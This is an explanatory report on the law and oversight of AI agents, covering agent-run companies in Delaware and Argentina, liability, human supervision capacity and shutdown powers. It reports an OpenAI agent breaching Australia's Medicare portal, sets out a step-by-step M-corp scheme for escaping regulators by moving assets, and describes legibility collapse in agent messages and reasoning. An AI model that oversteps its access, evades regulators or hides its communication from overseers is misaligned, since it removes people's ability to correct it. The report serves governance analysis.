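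The AIC itself pays. Its member is normally protected, including from claims under the law of agency, if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when the harm occurred. This means that the AIC must be able to pay its debts and hold at least a minimum amount of cash, which the Secretary of State would set. The draft gives no figure. The member loses this protection by using the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or by letting it do business that the member should have known was outside its stated purpose.

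The draft is less clear about whether the member must pay when a claim exceeds the AIC's assets. Those assets must exceed the AIC's liabilities, including possible ones, by more than the minimum amount, and the member must add capital to keep it that way. If the minimum is $100,000 and an AIC with $150,000 causes $2 million of damage, it would need more than $2.1 million to be adequately capitalised again, so the member would have to add over $1.95 million. Creditors can enforce this duty. But another clause frees the member from the AIC's debts, and after a dissolution the member's liability for remaining claims cannot exceed what it received from the AIC's assets. A court would have to decide which clause applies, and how much the victim could recover would depend on that decision.

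Many legal claims and most serious crimes require knowledge or intent, which are hard to prove for software. The draft's most original clause presumes that an agent knows any fact it holds or can work out from its training, and that it intends whatever consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. If an agent sells flood-damaged cars as undamaged, the AIC would have to rebut the presumption, and the buyer would not have to prove what happened inside the model.

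Before dealing with a customer, an AIC must disclose who its sponsor is, that the sponsor has limited liability, when the test ends and where to complain. The draft, read literally, lets an AIC deal only with organisations, because it permits tests only with counterparties and its definition of a counterparty leaves out individuals. This may be a drafting slip, as another clause sets out how counterparties can raise consumer complaints. A cyclist hit by an AIC's delivery van would not be a counterparty on any reading, and so would not receive the disclosures. The public would also see little of the trial, since records that companies submit to the state would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law.

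Under the draft, the member can dissolve an AIC at any time. The Secretary of State, who administers the trial, can order it dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its sponsor is breaking the law or harming residents. The sponsor can appeal to the trial's own committee, but the draft rules out the usual court review of the committee's decision. A creditor or the state's attorney general can also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve the AIC. Every applicant has to swear that it is technically able to switch the agent off.

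The proposal was still a draft on 19 November 2026, when Quinn reported that nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly. Because it includes a tax, it needs three-fifths of the votes in each house. The law would expire after three years unless the legislature extended it.

### The argument over Delaware

The main public case for the AIC comes from Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, who runs Norm Ai. In a Fortune commentary (2026), they argue that giving an autonomous system a legal form makes it "legible to law" and creates a defined party to hold responsible and seek damages from. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out that Patibanda-Sanchez would administer the trial and Nay founded the firm that is building it.

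Their argument is better than this conflict of interest suggests. Stan also cites a 2023 paper in *Science*, co-written by Nay, which found nothing in several states' existing laws that clearly stops an AI system from running a company. Agents already run businesses in practice. At Andon Market, an experimental shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026, an agent called Luna manages stock and prices and hires the staff. Unlike an ordinary company that hands the same work to software, an AIC would have to hold cash, keep a log and announce what it is.

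But the AIC is optional, so a sponsor that dislikes the cash requirement and the log can form an ordinary limited liability company and let an agent run it informally. Unless the law also restricts that option, the AIC will attract mostly careful sponsors. Others might still choose it for its stronger protection from liability, since the draft sets aside agency law in a way that ordinary company law does not.

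The Innovation Attorney, a newsletter on law and technology, doubts that the shield would hold. Courts sometimes make owners pay when they have misused a company, under a doctrine developed for companies where people take part in decisions. The activity log could also provide the evidence that defeats the shield, for instance by showing that the sponsor saw a problem and did nothing. The newsletter adds that Delaware earns more than $2 billion a year from registering companies, which gives it a reason to make the AIC permanent before any court has answered these questions.

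### Argentina's automated companies

President Javier Milei announced Argentina's plan in the *Financial Times* as one for "non-human corporations". The executive branch's text, *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), is dated 28 May and rewrites the country's entire company law. Only a few of its 277 articles concern software.

Under Article 14, a company of any type counts as automated if it does business through autonomous systems or AI agents and needs no employees or other people for its ordinary operations. It must include the word "Automatizada" in its name, and it is liable with its own assets for damage its systems cause. The article does not require insurance or a specific amount of capital.

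A separate chapter creates a company form for DAOs. Each company needs at least one human legal representative, who is liable only for deliberate harm, abuse of powers, or breaches of the law, the company's charter or instructions. The company must also be able to link every share to an identified owner.

Article 1 of the Argentine draft requires one or more persons to contribute to a company, though a person here can be another company. The promoter who sets up a DAO company has unlimited liability only for the obligations of forming and registering it, and that liability ends once the registry accepts the company. Nobody has to guarantee the company's business debts. Press accounts have described the plan as both more radical and more protective than its text. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes companies with no shareholders and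 a human promoter who must answer for the company's debts.

The rewrite's general rules contain a stronger safeguard. If someone uses a company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, a court can disregard the company's separate legal status and make its owners or controllers pay, without proof that they intended fraud. If a company mainly commits crimes, the court must dissolve it, and owners who cannot show good faith become liable for its debts.

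| | Delaware's AIC | Argentina's automated company | Argentina's DAO company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be human? | The member's representative; the member can be a company | Nobody, for ordinary operations | At least one legal representative |
| Who pays for harm? | The AIC; its member in cases such as fraud | The company; its controllers if a court looks past it | The company; its representative for certain kinds of misconduct |
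| What must it disclose? | Its status, sponsor, limited liability and end date, to each counterparty | Its status, in its name and charter | Its representative and the program that governs it, in its founding document |
| Who can shut it down? | Its member, the Secretary of State or a court | A court, if its main business is criminal | The same; it also dissolves if its program can no longer run |
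| Where does it stand? | A draft that nobody had introduced by 19 November 2026 | A bill that the government had sent to Congress by July 2026 | Part of the same bill |

The Argentine business newspaper El Cronista has asked who goes to jail or pays if an AI system commits fraud or bankrupts the company, since directors carry that risk today. A rival bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, would modernise company law but keep identifiable humans responsible.

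### Companies that copy themselves

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, a working paper, turn the question about jail into a broader argument. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, which opposes legal personhood for AI. They call companies run by software machine corporations, or M-corps, and argue that these would have the rights of companies without the threat that keeps companies in line. Markovic's account of the paper describes how a group of them could resist a regulator:

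1. The group registers thousands of M-corps in the Marshall Islands and does business in the United States or Europe.
2. When a regulator takes action against one, the group immediately files challenges in court.
3. It moves whatever assets the regulator could reach to sister companies.
4. It registers new companies to hold them.

Suppose an illegal scheme earns $1 million, the fine is $3 million, and the chance of being caught is 20 percent. The expected fine is $600,000, so the scheme pays. A human manager would also risk prison. If an M-corp has moved all but $100,000 out of reach, the expected loss falls to $20,000, and raising the fine makes no difference.

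Human fraudsters already use chains of shell companies in this way. Software would make the method cheaper, because each new company needs a director who can sign documents, answer letters and keep accounts, and agents can do that work for thousands of companies at once. It matters more whether a person owns the M-corps and collects the profits, because prosecutors can still go after that person. The argument is strongest for a group with no human owner, or one whose owner nobody can find.

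States create companies and can dissolve them, so *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the problem of switching off AI-run companies is already solved. This is true of each company separately, but dissolving one achieves little if its assets and software have moved to another by the time the order arrives.

Delaware's draft would slow the copying considerably. Each AIC needs its own capital, and each new kind of business needs a separate application to the state's committee. One AIC may not be the member of another, but the draft doesn't expressly stop an AIC from forming an ordinary company that then becomes the member of a second AIC. The committee could refuse the application, but only if it knew who was behind that company.

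AI agents are hard to hold responsible because they are so easy to copy, merge and delete that a victim may not know which one caused the harm. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a company, the "A-corp", that humans own and AI systems run. One A-corp could stand for hundreds of short-lived agents, so the victim could sue one lasting company and trace its human owner. The paper acknowledges that agents might set up a new A-corp for every copy, and urges courts to be quick to look past any company used for manipulation to whoever is behind it.

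Both papers therefore depend on a human who can be found. Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable person with real control over it and responsibility for what it does. They also propose a national register that links each agent to a human supervisor, a ban on AI reasoning that people cannot read, and banking rules that would cut off companies without an identifiable person in control. Under the identity scheme in *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating*, a company stays dormant if the chain of control behind it does not end in an accountable person.

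The requirement need not stop anyone from using agents. Chinese policy promotes businesses built on "one person + AI", according to Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on the Legal Status of AI-Empowered One-Person Companies* (2026). Hoel and Aguirre leave open the harder problem of how to prevent people from selling their names. Someone who takes $500 a month to be the accountable human for 200 companies is a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for systems they have little control over. Requiring real control helps only if a regulator checks that the person understands the business and can stop it.

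### Whether software should be a legal person

In all these proposals, the company is the legal person and the agent is only its manager. Some people would also give agents rights of their own. The dispute is confusing because "person" has two legal meanings. A natural person is a human being, with basic rights that no state may take away. A juridical person, such as a company, is an entity created by law that can own property, sign contracts and appear in court.

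Hoel and Aguirre reject both natural and juridical personhood for AI. They argue that natural personhood requires consciousness, which current neural networks probably lack, and that juridical personhood would produce M-corps. Most of the public seems to agree with them. The Future of Life Institute cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 percent of registered American voters wanted AI always to be a tool under human control, and 11 percent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

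The best-known argument for giving AI systems limited rights is that it would make humans safer. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They reason that an advanced system with no rights has nothing to lose by fighting the people who could switch it off, but if it can trade and keep what it earns, it gains more from peace than from conflict. The argument applies to systems with lasting goals of their own, and it offers little help to someone overcharged by a hotel's booking agent today.

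The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that countries which grant AI legal personhood could become "AI states", where non-human companies in effect rule people. The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) replies that companies already pursue profit like non-human minds, regardless of the harm to people. The comparison is fair, but companies today also depend on staff who can refuse an order, leak a document or go to prison. A company run by software agents could have none of these checks.

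At least four American states ban legal personhood for AI. Markovic explains that these bans would barely affect an M-corp, because it would be an ordinary company run by software. It therefore matters less to a victim whether an agent is legally a person than whether someone has set aside money to pay compensation.

Compulsory capital or insurance addresses that directly. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots and a possible status of "electronic person" for the most autonomous ones. More than 150 experts signed an open letter opposing that status, but insurance can be made compulsory without it.

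Requiring capital and requiring insurance have different effects. Suppose an agent-run company has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $5 million of damage, which costs its victims an average of $50,000 a year. If the law requires only $100,000 of capital, the company can lose no more than that, so the risk costs it an average of $1,000 a year and it has little reason to spend $20,000 on a safer system. An insurer that had to cover the full $5 million would charge at least $50,000 a year, but might charge less if the company used the safer system. Delaware's draft relies on capital and merely permits insurance.

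Agent-run companies are hard to insure. Insurers need records of past losses to set a price, and these companies have hardly any. A fault in one widely used model could also cause thousands of policyholders to claim in the same week, as happens after a flood.

### The breach of Medicare's portal

In 2026 the Australian government found that it is not enough to have a well-known, solvent company to blame. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and his government began planning tougher rules for AI.

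Some older legal rules would apply to the breach better than others. Agency law mainly helps people who have made a deal with an agent, and Medicare had not. Product liability law would be of little use unless the breach injured someone or damaged property. Laws against hacking usually require a person who knew that the access was unauthorised, and there may be no such person if nobody told the agent to break in. A claim that OpenAI had been careless would be more promising, and in a Californian court AB 316 would stop the company from arguing in its defence that the agent had acted autonomously.

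None of these rules can work until somebody knows about the breach. In Bovens's terms, the actor was easy to identify and forums had the power to question it, but for at least two months the government had no reason to ask. Patients can change a password or watch for fraud only after hearing that an intruder may have seen their records. In a case like this, a duty to tell the victim within days would probably have done more good than a new rule about who pays.

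## How much people can supervise

Supervision is meant to catch bad decisions while agents are still working, whereas liability determines who pays after something has gone wrong.

Suppose that a freight company uses 1,000 agents to book lorries, reroute deliveries and pay invoices, and that one of them is about to pay a fraudulent haulier. To prevent this, a supervisor needs a record of the payment, enough understanding to see why the agent is making it, time to look, the skill to recognise a false invoice, and the authority to overrule the agent. Each of these becomes harder to secure as agents become more numerous and faster:

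| What a supervisor needs | With more agents | With faster agents |
|---|---|---|
| Records | The evidence for one decision lies in several agents' logs, some of them at other companies | Logs grow faster than anyone can read them |
| Understanding | The cause of a decision may be something that other agents did | The situation changes before the supervisor has worked it out |
| Time | Each decision gets a smaller share of the working day | The action takes effect before anyone has read about it |
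| Skill | Supervisors do less of the work themselves and lose practice | People take over only in emergencies, when the work is hardest |
| Authority | The supervisor can overrule the company's own agents but not the agents they deal with | The right to refuse turns into a right to complain afterwards |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes auditability, which means that someone can reconstruct what an agent did, from legibility, which means that people can understand it. The freight company's log might show that an agent exchanged 61 messages with a haulier and then paid €18,400 at 2:14 in the morning. Even a complete record like this would not explain why the agent trusted the haulier. The document calls for explanations to be accessible to outsiders affected by the decision, as well as to the company's own staff.

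Authority depends on who owns the other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and the open internet, where nobody is in charge. The freight company can pause its own agents. At a port with shared rules it can ask the operator to act, and on the open internet it may not know whose agent it is dealing with.

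### Twenty thousand decisions an hour

If each of the 1,000 agents takes 20 consequential actions an hour, together they take 20,000. A supervisor who spends two minutes on each action can review 30 an hour, so reviewing all of them takes about 667 people at a time. Because the agents work all 168 hours of the week and each supervisor works 40, the company would need about 2,800 supervisors, nearly three for every agent. If the agents became ten times as fast, it would need 28,000.

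Requiring approval in advance reduces these numbers, because the agents have to wait. An agent that takes 20 actions an hour acts every three minutes. A two-minute review stretches that to five minutes, which cuts the agent to 12 actions an hour. The company loses 40 percent of its agents' speed and still has to pay 400 reviewers at a time. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the cost of effective oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work without people.

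Checking a random 1 percent takes far fewer people. About seven can review the 200 decisions an hour, but any single bad action has a 99 percent chance of going unreviewed.

Reviewers who check a random 1 percent sample are more likely to find faults that recur. A fault has to occur 69 times before there is an even chance that the sample contains an instance, and 299 times before the chance reaches 95 percent. The reviewers would soon find examples of an agent overpaying every haulier by 2 percent, but they would almost certainly miss a single load of vaccines sent to a depot without refrigeration.

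### Sorting by risk

Most companies would therefore review the riskiest decisions instead of a random sample. Software could score each action by its cost, whether anyone can reverse it and whether the other party is new, then send the riskiest 2 percent to a person.

Suppose that 20 of the 20,000 hourly decisions are harmful and that the sorting software puts 18 of them in the top 2 percent:

| Arrangement | Decisions reviewed per hour | People needed at a time | Harmful decisions that reach a person, out of 20 |
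|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 20,000 | 667 | 20 |
| Random 1 percent | 200 | 7 | 0.2 on average |
| Riskiest 2 percent, two minutes each | 400 | 14 | 18 |
| Riskiest 2 percent, ten minutes each | 400 | 67 | 18 |

Fourteen people now see 90 times as many harmful decisions as seven people did with a random sample. This is the best argument that people can supervise large numbers of agents.

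It depends on the figure of 18, which is an assumption about the sorting software. Someone has to know in advance what a harmful decision looks like. A fraud that resembles earlier frauds will score high, but a new kind may look like an ordinary payment. The method also assumes that the harm lies in single decisions. When two booksellers' programs raised the price of a textbook to $23 million, each price change followed the same modest rule, so a system that scored each change separately could have approved them for weeks.

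The assumed time per decision is also doubtful, because the risky cases are usually the complicated ones. If they take ten minutes each, the company again needs 67 people.

The company could test the sorting by also reviewing a random 1 percent of the decisions that scored low, which would take another seven people. But only 2 of the 19,600 low-scoring decisions each hour are harmful, so the reviewers would come across one about every 50 hours. If the sorting got worse, they might need weeks to notice.

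### People as monitors

All these calculations assume that reviewers will recognise a harmful decision when they see one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, mostly watching and taking over when something fails. After about half an hour, even a motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens. Operators also lose skills they do not practise, even though an emergency demands more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

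"Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper, argues that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check them step by step in real time. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

Reading invoices is less monotonous than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly. But experiments on tasks that require active decisions have found a related problem called *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking other evidence.

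In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that usually alerted them to important events. Students with the aid responded to 59 percent of the events it missed, compared with 97 percent of the same events for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though their gauges were correct.

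Professionals do it as well. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
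| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience more than doubled radiologists' chance of resisting a wrong suggestion, but even the most experienced misread most of the scans where the suggestion was wrong. This matters to a company that plans to give agents the routine work that would have given its future supervisors that experience.

If the freight company's reviewers caught harmful decisions at the students' rate of 59 percent, they would stop about 11 of the 18 that reached them, and 9 of the original 20 would go ahead. The rate could easily be lower, because only one flagged decision in 22 is harmful. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right more than 95 percent of the time, and for most of the week nobody could distinguish that reviewer from a careful one.

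*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. It finds that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight and that the policies legitimize flawed systems. An agency can justify adopting a controversial algorithm by saying that an official will make the final decision, and the official can end up in a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the algorithm's errors.

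Green would place the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to show that the algorithm suits the task and give evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case. Agencies could still use human review, which in the mammography experiment corrected some wrong suggestions at every level of experience, but they could not count a reviewer as a safeguard until they had measured how many errors the reviewer catches.

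### Legibility collapse

Even a skilled and attentive reviewer cannot supervise agents without being able to read what they write. Reid and colleagues call it *legibility collapse* when agents' messages to each other drift from ordinary language towards formats that people cannot interpret without special tools. This can happen even if no agent is trying to hide anything, because short messages cost less and arrive sooner, and a format that has worked once tends to stay in use.

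In the freight company, an agent might first write "Lorry 14 will reach Rotterdam two hours late, please hold the dock." It might later shorten this to "14 RTM +2 hold", which a new employee could still work out. If two-hour delays are common, the agents may settle on "14h", and after another month "h" may cover the dock, the delay and the usual fee for waiting. Each step saves a little money. The logs remain complete, so the company may discover the problem only when a customer disputes the fee and nobody can explain it.

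People use shorthand too. A pharmacist reads "b.i.d." on a prescription as "twice a day", and patients are no worse off because the abbreviation has a fixed meaning that anyone can look up. A manager can order the agents inside one company to keep a dictionary of their shorthand, but nobody has the job of maintaining one for agents with many different owners.

There is some evidence of the early stages. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes agents that left messages for one another in a cache, a storage area that nobody administered. One agent began its messages with "zz", which put them at the top because the tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, and the others copied it. The agents also adopted words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage shared resources. A person can read all of this, but has to know how the tool sorts its entries to make sense of "zz". The agents developed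 these conventions for efficiency, as in the naming game, and their language was still far from collapse.

Training can also make the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts harder to read. Reid and colleagues cite Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Fable 5, which discusses the model's tendency to produce unreadable reasoning after the company optimised it for performance. A developer may therefore have to choose between a more capable agent and one that people can follow, and competition encourages developers to choose the more capable one.

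One countermeasure is to make agents attach a readable justification to each message in which they hand work to another agent. Reid and colleagues warn that the justification may not match the reasoning that produced the decision. They leave open whether every action needs to be readable or whether tools that translate messages on request would be enough. Translation on request would probably be enough for the freight company's dock times, but it would not be enough for payments that a person must approve before they go out, because the approver would have nothing to read.

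### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is probably the best-known legal rule on human oversight. It covers high-risk systems, which include software for deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, so it would probably apply to the agents that allocate council flats and probably not to an agent that books lorries. Classification is often uncertain. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent.

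The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
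- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

These requirements correspond fairly well to understanding, skill and authority, but none of them covers time. The article sets no minimum number of reviewers or minutes per decision. It only requires, as a general rule, that oversight be proportionate to the risks, the context and the system's autonomy. A city could argue that having seven people check 1 percent of decisions is proportionate.

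Requiring people to "remain aware" of automation bias also offers limited protection. In a 2000 experiment, *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and two colleagues found that training people about the bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing events that the machine had missed. Two-person crews did no better than individuals. For systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm each match separately, with exceptions for policing and border control. Separate checks may work better than a crew sharing one screen.

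Gardhouse and colleagues find a larger gap in the duties of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Providers must design for oversight and specify measures for deployers to carry out. Deployers must assign competent people and monitor the system, but the authors see no clear duty to carry out the specified measures. The gap may be narrower than they suggest, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which could include "review every eviction before it takes effect". Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this general duty extends to complex oversight arrangements. If they are right, the city that runs the housing agents has fewer obligations than the company that made them.

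Their broader objection is that Article 14 assumes people can follow what a system is doing in real time and can halt or reverse it. This is difficult with agents, which work at superhuman speed and scale and may pass tasks to other agents. Providers may also be unable to explain the results, because the companies that supply the underlying models do not have to disclose enough about them.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027 respectively. A summary of the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) explains that the delay is meant to ensure the necessary standards and support are in place first. Until then,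 a city could install housing agents without meeting Article 14.

### Where people still steer the work

People still keep track of what agents do in programming, one of the most automated kinds of work, despite what the arithmetic might suggest. AI wrote 75 percent of Google's new code by April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, but engineers still had to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). At Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute in October, according to "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" (Decrypt, October 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, and concluded that some parts of the work were becoming automated "but humans remain involved".

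A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. The two accounts differ on how much AI speeds up the work, but people take part in it in both.

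The 88 percent figure is good evidence that people can stay involved in most decisions under heavy automation, but it doesn't measure how closely they look. Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 changes a day, with people involved in 880 of them. If agents raise the total to 3,000 and the share stays the same, people are involved in 2,640, and each change gets a third of the attention unless the laboratory hires more engineers. The other 12 percent may still have been checked, since an engineer can approve a change without having steered it.

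Programming is also unusually easy to supervise. Reid and colleagues call it an exception because other programs can test the results and errors surface quickly. Housing officers, by contrast, have no automatic test to show that agents have ranked the wrong family first. Version histories record each change, and a change can wait for approval without stranding a vehicle. For now, at least, the reviewers are engineers who can write code themselves.

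Even for AI research, nobody has the data to tell whether oversight is keeping up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for the extent of automation and its effects, because existing data consist mainly of tests of what models can do. Regular figures on how long people spend on each change and how often they reject changes would be more informative than the share of changes that involve a person.

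### Agents that check other agents

Other agents can read the 20,000 decisions an hour that people cannot. In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer caught nearly every cheat. The freight company could have a second agent examine every payment and send only the doubtful ones to a person.

Whether review by an agent counts as supervision depends less on the agent's skill than on who chooses it, who writes its criteria and who hears its objections. Company accounts raise the same problem. Investors do not let even an excellent bookkeeper certify her own books, and the law often requires an outside auditor. The simulated towns needed a similar rule because, without one, a dishonest host judged complaints about its own agents.

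A second reviewer from another company is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the first reviewer misses 10 percent of the 20 harmful decisions each hour, so 2 get through. If the second also misses 10 percent, but independently of the first, 0.2 an hour get through, or about one every five hours. If both run on the same model and have the same blind spots, the second may catch nothing that the first missed.

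People would then supervise the reviewers. The freight company could plant 200 fraudulent invoices a week and count how many the reviewing agent stops, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to test their screeners. If the agent stops 190, the company has measured a detection rate of 95 percent, which it could not have learned from reading a few logs. But the test covers only the kinds of fraud that someone thought to plant.

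People could also hear appeals. If the reviewing agent wrongly blocks one payment in 200, it makes 100 such errors an hour, and about 17 people could handle all the appeals at ten minutes each. An honest haulier whose payment has stopped has good reason to complain, so the people hearing appeals get cases that someone has already identified as probably wrong. Appeals don't help people who don't know that an agent has harmed them, such as a haulier that never received an offer of work.

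Public authorities would have to inspect these arrangements in turn, and few have the staff. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the European Union's AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025, spread over six units with many duties besides overseeing agents. METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models, had 30 people working almost entirely on the risks of agents. Senior technical jobs at the AI Office paid between $52,000 and $109,000, against $241,000 to $422,000 in the European offices of leading AI companies. An office of that size could ask a freight company for the results of its planted invoices but could not check the payments itself.

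## Stopping, reversing and shutting down agent systems

A supervisor who spots a harmful decision still needs the power to do something about it. Stopping an agent can mean any of five things, and someone who holds one of these powers often lacks the others:

| Power | What it does | Who must hold it | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Halts actions for a time | Whoever sees the harm first, including software | The pause reaches every agent involved, and waiting does little damage |
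| Restrict | Forbids some actions and allows the rest | The operator, or a regulator that controls the permission to act | The harmful activity can be separated from the rest, and someone can check compliance |
| Reverse | Undoes completed acts | Whoever keeps the record, such as a bank, an exchange or a court | The money or goods are still within reach, and a rule says which acts qualify |
| Replace | Puts another agent or a person in charge while the service continues | The owner, or a court if the owner refuses | A tested substitute exists and has the records and passwords it needs |
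| Shut down | Ends the system for good | A body that answers to the people affected and hears the owner's appeal | Every copy stops, and people can get the service some other way |

Many people can safely hold the power to pause an agent system, because a mistaken pause usually does little harm. In a factory, for example, any assembly-line worker can press the emergency stop, but only the owner or a court can close the factory.

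People who ask for a shutdown often want a replacement. A city that loses confidence in its housing agents still wants its flats filled. It wants officers or other agents to take over the next morning, with files they can read, and it wants the old agents' passwords to stop working.

### How harm adds up before a stop

A simple relation gives the harm that an agent does before someone stops it:

harm before a stop = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

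If a freight company's agent overpays hauliers by €200 a minute, and the company takes three hours to notice, an hour to decide what to do and ten minutes to cut off the agent, it loses €50,000 over the 250 minutes. An off switch that works in one minute would save only €1,800, while noticing the problem in half the time would save €18,000.

The relation assumes that harm accumulates at a steady rate, so four hours of delay cause four times as much harm as one hour. If the fault spreads from agent to agent and the rate doubles every hour, four hours cause 15 times as much harm as the first hour (1 + 2 + 4 + 8).

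### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American trading firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, reconstructed what happened (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

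In late July, a Knight technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the exchanges, but missed the eighth. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 the firm had moved the part of the code that signaled when an order was complete, and never retested Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened, 212 customer orders activated it, and the server kept sending orders to the exchanges after those customer orders had been filled, making 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

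The next day, Popper (2012) reported in the *New York Times* that Knight had lost $440 million, or "$10 million a minute". WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results* reports that Knight later raised its figure for the trading loss to $457.6 million. Over 45 minutes, the two figures average $9.8 million and $10.2 million a minute. At these average rates, a stop after five minutes would have limited the loss to between $49 million and $51 million.

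The true figure would probably have been lower. Knight lost much of the money when it sold the shares, and a smaller holding is easier to sell without pushing down the price. The firm also made the fault worse partway through. However, nobody has published the loss minute by minute, and trading may have been fastest at the start.

Most of the delay was in deciding what to do. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about an error named "Power Peg disabled", starting at 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up. They had no procedure for halting the program and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so the technicians tried to repair it while it kept trading.

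In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused the old function to run on those servers as well. Reverting to an earlier version of a program is safe only if the earlier version is sound.

An automatic limit would have stopped the program without anyone having to decide to stop it. The mistaken trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders. By the end, the firm held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning them. At the average pace of about $2.5 million a second, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. Even a $200 million limit, high enough not to interfere with ordinary business, would have stopped the program after about 80 seconds, at a cost of roughly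 $13 million.

Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, so it knew how to build them. Since 2011, an SEC rule had required brokers to have controls that block orders above preset limits. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

### The Flash Crash

An automatic pause worked in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, but it solved only part of the problem. The crash began in a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The timetable below comes from a report by SEC and CFTC staff. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the report's summary.

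| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 contracts worth $4.1 billion. It aims for 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, at any price |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell contracts they have just bought. Volume rises, so the fund's program sells faster. The price falls by about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders pass contracts back and forth, trading over 27,000 but keeping only about 200. The price falls by another 1.7 percent |
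| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's software pauses trading in the contract for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Buyers disappear from parts of the share market. Some shares sell for a penny, others for $100,000 |
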